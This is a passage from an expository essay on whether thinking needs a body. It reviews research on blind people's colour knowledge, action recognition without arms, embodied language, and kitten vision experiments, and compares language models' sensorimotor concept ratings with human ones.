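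To study how such inferences work, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various man-made objects were likely to have. Both groups expected a fairy tale book to have more colours than an instruction manual. A blind participant explained that colours catch a child's attention, while a sighted one said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful. The blind group's answers correlated strongly (0.82) with separate ratings of how useful colour was to each object. Learning about colour this way involves reasoning about what the object's maker wanted, so it depends on understanding other minds.

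Blind people do not pick up everything that sighted people do. When participants in the animal study ordered 13 animals by size, blind people matched the usual sighted order about 50% of the time and sighted people about 81%. Blind people do pick up some subtler associations. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who went blind early in life share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

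All these participants could hear, touch and move, so the studies show how well language and inference can make up for one missing sense, but not what would happen without any senses.

### Actions without arms

According to motor simulation theories, people understand an action by unconsciously imitating it in the parts of the brain that control movement. If so, someone born without arms should find it hard to understand other people's arm movements.

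Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, ran eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened arms. Despite some variation, these participants recognised, predicted and remembered arm actions as efficiently as other people. They also made the same mistake of seeing a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, which researchers had taken as a sign that observers simulate the movement in their own motor system.

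The sample was only five people, and the two researchers later qualified their conclusion. For *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023), they tested three more people and compared all eight with 27 controls:

1. Participants watched an actress mime actions such as playing the guitar, in clips that grew from a third of a second to more than two and a half seconds. People born without arms needed no more of the clip than the controls did.
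2. Participants then watched actions reduced to 12 moving dots, which marked the actor's main joints. The seven people who had legs but not typical arms recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions and 18 out of 20 leg actions. The controls recognised 14 and 17. The eighth person, born without typical arms or legs, did worse than the controls on both.
3. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, both groups recognised nearly all of them.

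Experience moving one's own arms seems to help when the picture is poor, but people don't need it to recognise an action they can see clearly. The evidence is thin. Some of the eight had fingers or working hands, and a lifetime of watching others may have taught them to compensate visually.

The evidence on faces, which matter more than arms to a poker player, is similar. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that people whose faces had been paralysed from birth could recognise expressions efficiently without being able to copy them. This shows that people can read a face without imitating it, though most may still use imitation.

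### Sentences and movements

A famous study seemed to show that people use their motor system to understand language. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to move a hand towards or away from themselves to indicate whether a sentence made sense. People started moving sooner when the direction matched the action in the sentence, such as towards themselves after "Art handed you the pen" or away after "You handed the pen to Art". Psychologists call this the action-sentence compatibility effect. In one experiment with 35 people, it was 155 milliseconds, or almost 9% of the average response time.

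Eighteen laboratories then tried to reproduce it with a plan they had published in advance. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, recruited 1,492 people and analysed results from 1,278. Glenberg and Kaschak were both on the team. These were the average times, in milliseconds, that native English speakers took to start moving:

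| | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes action towards the listener | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence describes action away from the listener | 1,941 | 1,942 |

If the effect were real, the fastest time in each row would be where the two directions match. Instead, moving away took one millisecond longer after both kinds of sentence. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect.

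*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper by researchers who study embodied language, replies that the procedure was complicated and that the near-zero average combines two groups of people. Matching directions seemed to speed up responses in one group and slow them down in the other. This difference might be worth investigating, but the slower responses give little support to a theory that predicted faster ones.

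The failed replication doesn't refute embodied theories of language in general. Morey and colleagues tested one version of one experiment, and brain scans show activity in motor areas when people read about actions. But that activity could be a by-product of understanding. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes three possibilities: simulating an experience could be necessary for understanding a word, helpful but not necessary, or neither. The dot experiment concerned watching actions, not reading about them, but its results fit the second possibility best.

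### The kittens in the carousel

The best-known evidence on the other side is a 1963 experiment with kittens. Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs in the dark, apart from sessions in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair could walk around, while the other sat in a basket pulled along by the first kitten's movements, so the two saw much the same things. Held and Hein then put the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just below it on one side and a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, but those that had been carried didn't seem to tell the two sides apart.

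A follow-up in 1970 addressed the possibility that being carried had simply made the passengers timid or sluggish. It gave each kitten both experiences, with one eye open while it walked and the other open while it rode. The same kitten then avoided the cliff when it used the eye that had been open during walking, but failed to when it used the other.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues gave the passenger kittens toy racing cars to watch, and they did learn to recognise depth. The original passengers may therefore have failed because they were bored and paid little attention, although it isn't obvious how boredom would affect one eye more than the other.

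The passengers had bodies with working legs and eyes but lacked control over what they saw. If Held and Hein were right, their finding favours the view that a learner needs to act and observe the results, which a program exploring a simulated building can also do.

However, Held's experiments with people suggest that the kind of control matters. People wearing prisms that shifted their view to one side learned to correct for it by walking around, but not by steering themselves in a wheelchair. Experiments like these are about learning to see and move, so they support the claim that bodily skills need bodily practice, but they provide much less evidence about whether reasoning does.

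### How closely language models match people

Researchers can ask language models the same questions about words that psychologists ask people. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, testing the older models GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini on about 4,400 words. The models rated, for example, how exciting a flower is and how much people experience it by smell or through movements of the torso. The researchers compared these ratings with existing ones from more than 4,000 people.

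People don't fully agree with each other on such ratings, so the fairest test is whether a model agrees with a person about as well as another person does. This is how often the models showed no sign of falling short:

| Type of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the senses or movement | 16 of 28 comparisons | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

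The models matched people best on features such as emotional tone, less well on the senses and worst on movement. The gap between the senses and movement is less certain, because another analysis found no significant difference between them in Google's two models. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images as well as text, came closer to people on visual features.

A newer study suggests that the remaining gap is partly in what words bring to mind. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four things that each noun brought to mind. They sorted the answers into senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social life, and plain word association. Then they compared the models' answers with people's, checking, for example, whether the words that drew more emotional answers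 from people also drew more from the models. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97.

The human answers came from a study in German and the models worked with English translations, which could account for part of the gap. Translation probably isn't the main cause, because a second experiment with different words and categories gave a similar result (0.33 compared with 0.91).

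The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 named qualities, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best one reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models gave more human-like ratings, but their free answers weren't reliably more human-like. So the models can report how people connect a word with emotion when asked, but they don't bring up those connections as people do.

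Their main shortfall was that they mentioned emotions and internal states too rarely. They also relied too much on word association. Their overall share of answers about the senses and movement was close to the human share, but they often gave those answers for different words than people did. This pattern differs slightly from what Xu and colleagues found, and it fits Damasio's emphasis on feelings at least as well as it fits theories about limbs.

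This gap could matter in strategic games like Schelling's, where two people succeed by thinking of the same thing. The models' answers were also much closer to each other than to people's answers. Two models might therefore coordinate more easily with each other than with a person, unless they reason about what a person would think of.

### Closing the gap with more training

Training can narrow the gap without giving the model any senses. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model, on people's ratings of 2,358 words for 11 kinds of sensory and bodily experience. On 1,572 other words, the correlation between the model's pattern of similarities among words and the human pattern rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

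Some of what it learned was fairly general. A version trained only on Dutch ratings reached 0.577 on English words. The match on movement also improved, from 0.105 to 0.345, even though the Dutch ratings covered the senses but not movement.

But when Wu and colleagues trained the model on multiple-choice questions about perception instead, its ratings hardly improved. The model may partly have learned how people use a scale from 0 to 5, rather than what it is like to smell or grasp something. Still, ratings for a few thousand words supplied much of the information the model seemed to be missing, so its lack of senses didn't make that information impossible to learn.

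### Proofs, diagnoses and drawer handles

Systems without bodies have done difficult intellectual work despite these differences. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about shapes. The model constructed spaces that can be matched to an ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. A computer has checked the proof of the main result. People can't see or handle four-dimensional spheres either, so their bodies may have given them little advantage on this problem.

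*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a test in which an AI system and generalist physicians asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The system had never felt pain or examined anyone. But because the cases were simulated, it didn't have to find a swelling by touch or notice that a patient looked frightened.

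Ordinary physical tasks have been much harder to automate. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests like adults, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement had improved over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while abstract thought was a recent addition. Walking seems easier than reasoning because people are better at it.

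Robots have made progress since then. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though it could still fail to open drawers with unfamiliar handles. Newer robots may well do better. But opening those drawers would have been easy for a ten-year-old, unlike the four-dimensional problem, which no mathematician had managed to settle.

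Part of the reason may be the data. People have written down an enormous number of arguments, but they rarely describe how hard to grip a handle, and few could if they tried. Xu and colleagues' models were weakest on movement, which fits this explanation.

Moravec's paradox suggests that a definition of intelligence based on games and proofs leaves out some very difficult abilities. But it doesn't seem to support the idea that real intelligence is bodily, which Brooks hoped to show with his layered robots. If abstract reasoning had to be built on bodily skill, machines should have learned to open drawers before they could do topology, and the reverse happened.

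### Borrowed knowledge

A critic could accept all these results and reply that they depend on what people with bodies learned first. A language model can describe roses as sweet-smelling because people smelled them and wrote about it. Xu and colleagues mention that GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years.

A model's borrowing from human experience is sometimes easy to see. Hauptman and colleagues gave their colour task to a version of GPT-4 trained only on text. Asked about the instruction manual, it answered that "most I've seen" have a base colour and black text, although it had never seen anything. Its estimates correlated with those of individual people at about 0.5, so it had learned a good deal about colour, but it judged scrapbooking tape to be far more colourful than people did. The researchers leave open whether it reasons about why objects have colours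 or imitates such reasoning using a vast memory.

Bodies played a part in producing the data for every language model so far. The objection infers from this that a thinker needs a body of its own, which doesn't follow. Someone born blind learns about colour largely from people who can see, but when she works out that a new children's toy is probably colourful, she does the reasoning herself. Doctors diagnose many diseases they have never had, using other people's descriptions of the symptoms.

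Borrowing can't fully explain the OpenAI model's disproof, because nobody had written one for it to copy. The model did rely on concepts that mathematicians with bodies had developed over centuries. AlphaZero relied much less on people, since it learned chess without any human games. A system can therefore acquire at least one kind of expertise without learning from records of what people with bodies did, though people did invent the game.

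The blind participants and the language models both have words that already mean something to the people who use them. This brings back the symbol grounding problem. If a word can get its meaning through a chain of speakers, as Chalmers suggests, then someone near the start of the chain needs contact with the thing itself, but a later speaker may not. A critic who thinks each thinker must ground its own words will reject this, but must also explain why people born blind can reason so well about colour.

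The objection is more convincing about knowledge that nobody has written down yet. If a new disease appears, a model can't learn its symptoms from old textbooks, and someone has to examine the first patients. Cameras, thermometers and laboratory tests could supply many of the findings, and a program could choose which tests to run next. The program would need sensors and a way to carry out the tests, but it wouldn't need a body that could catch the disease.
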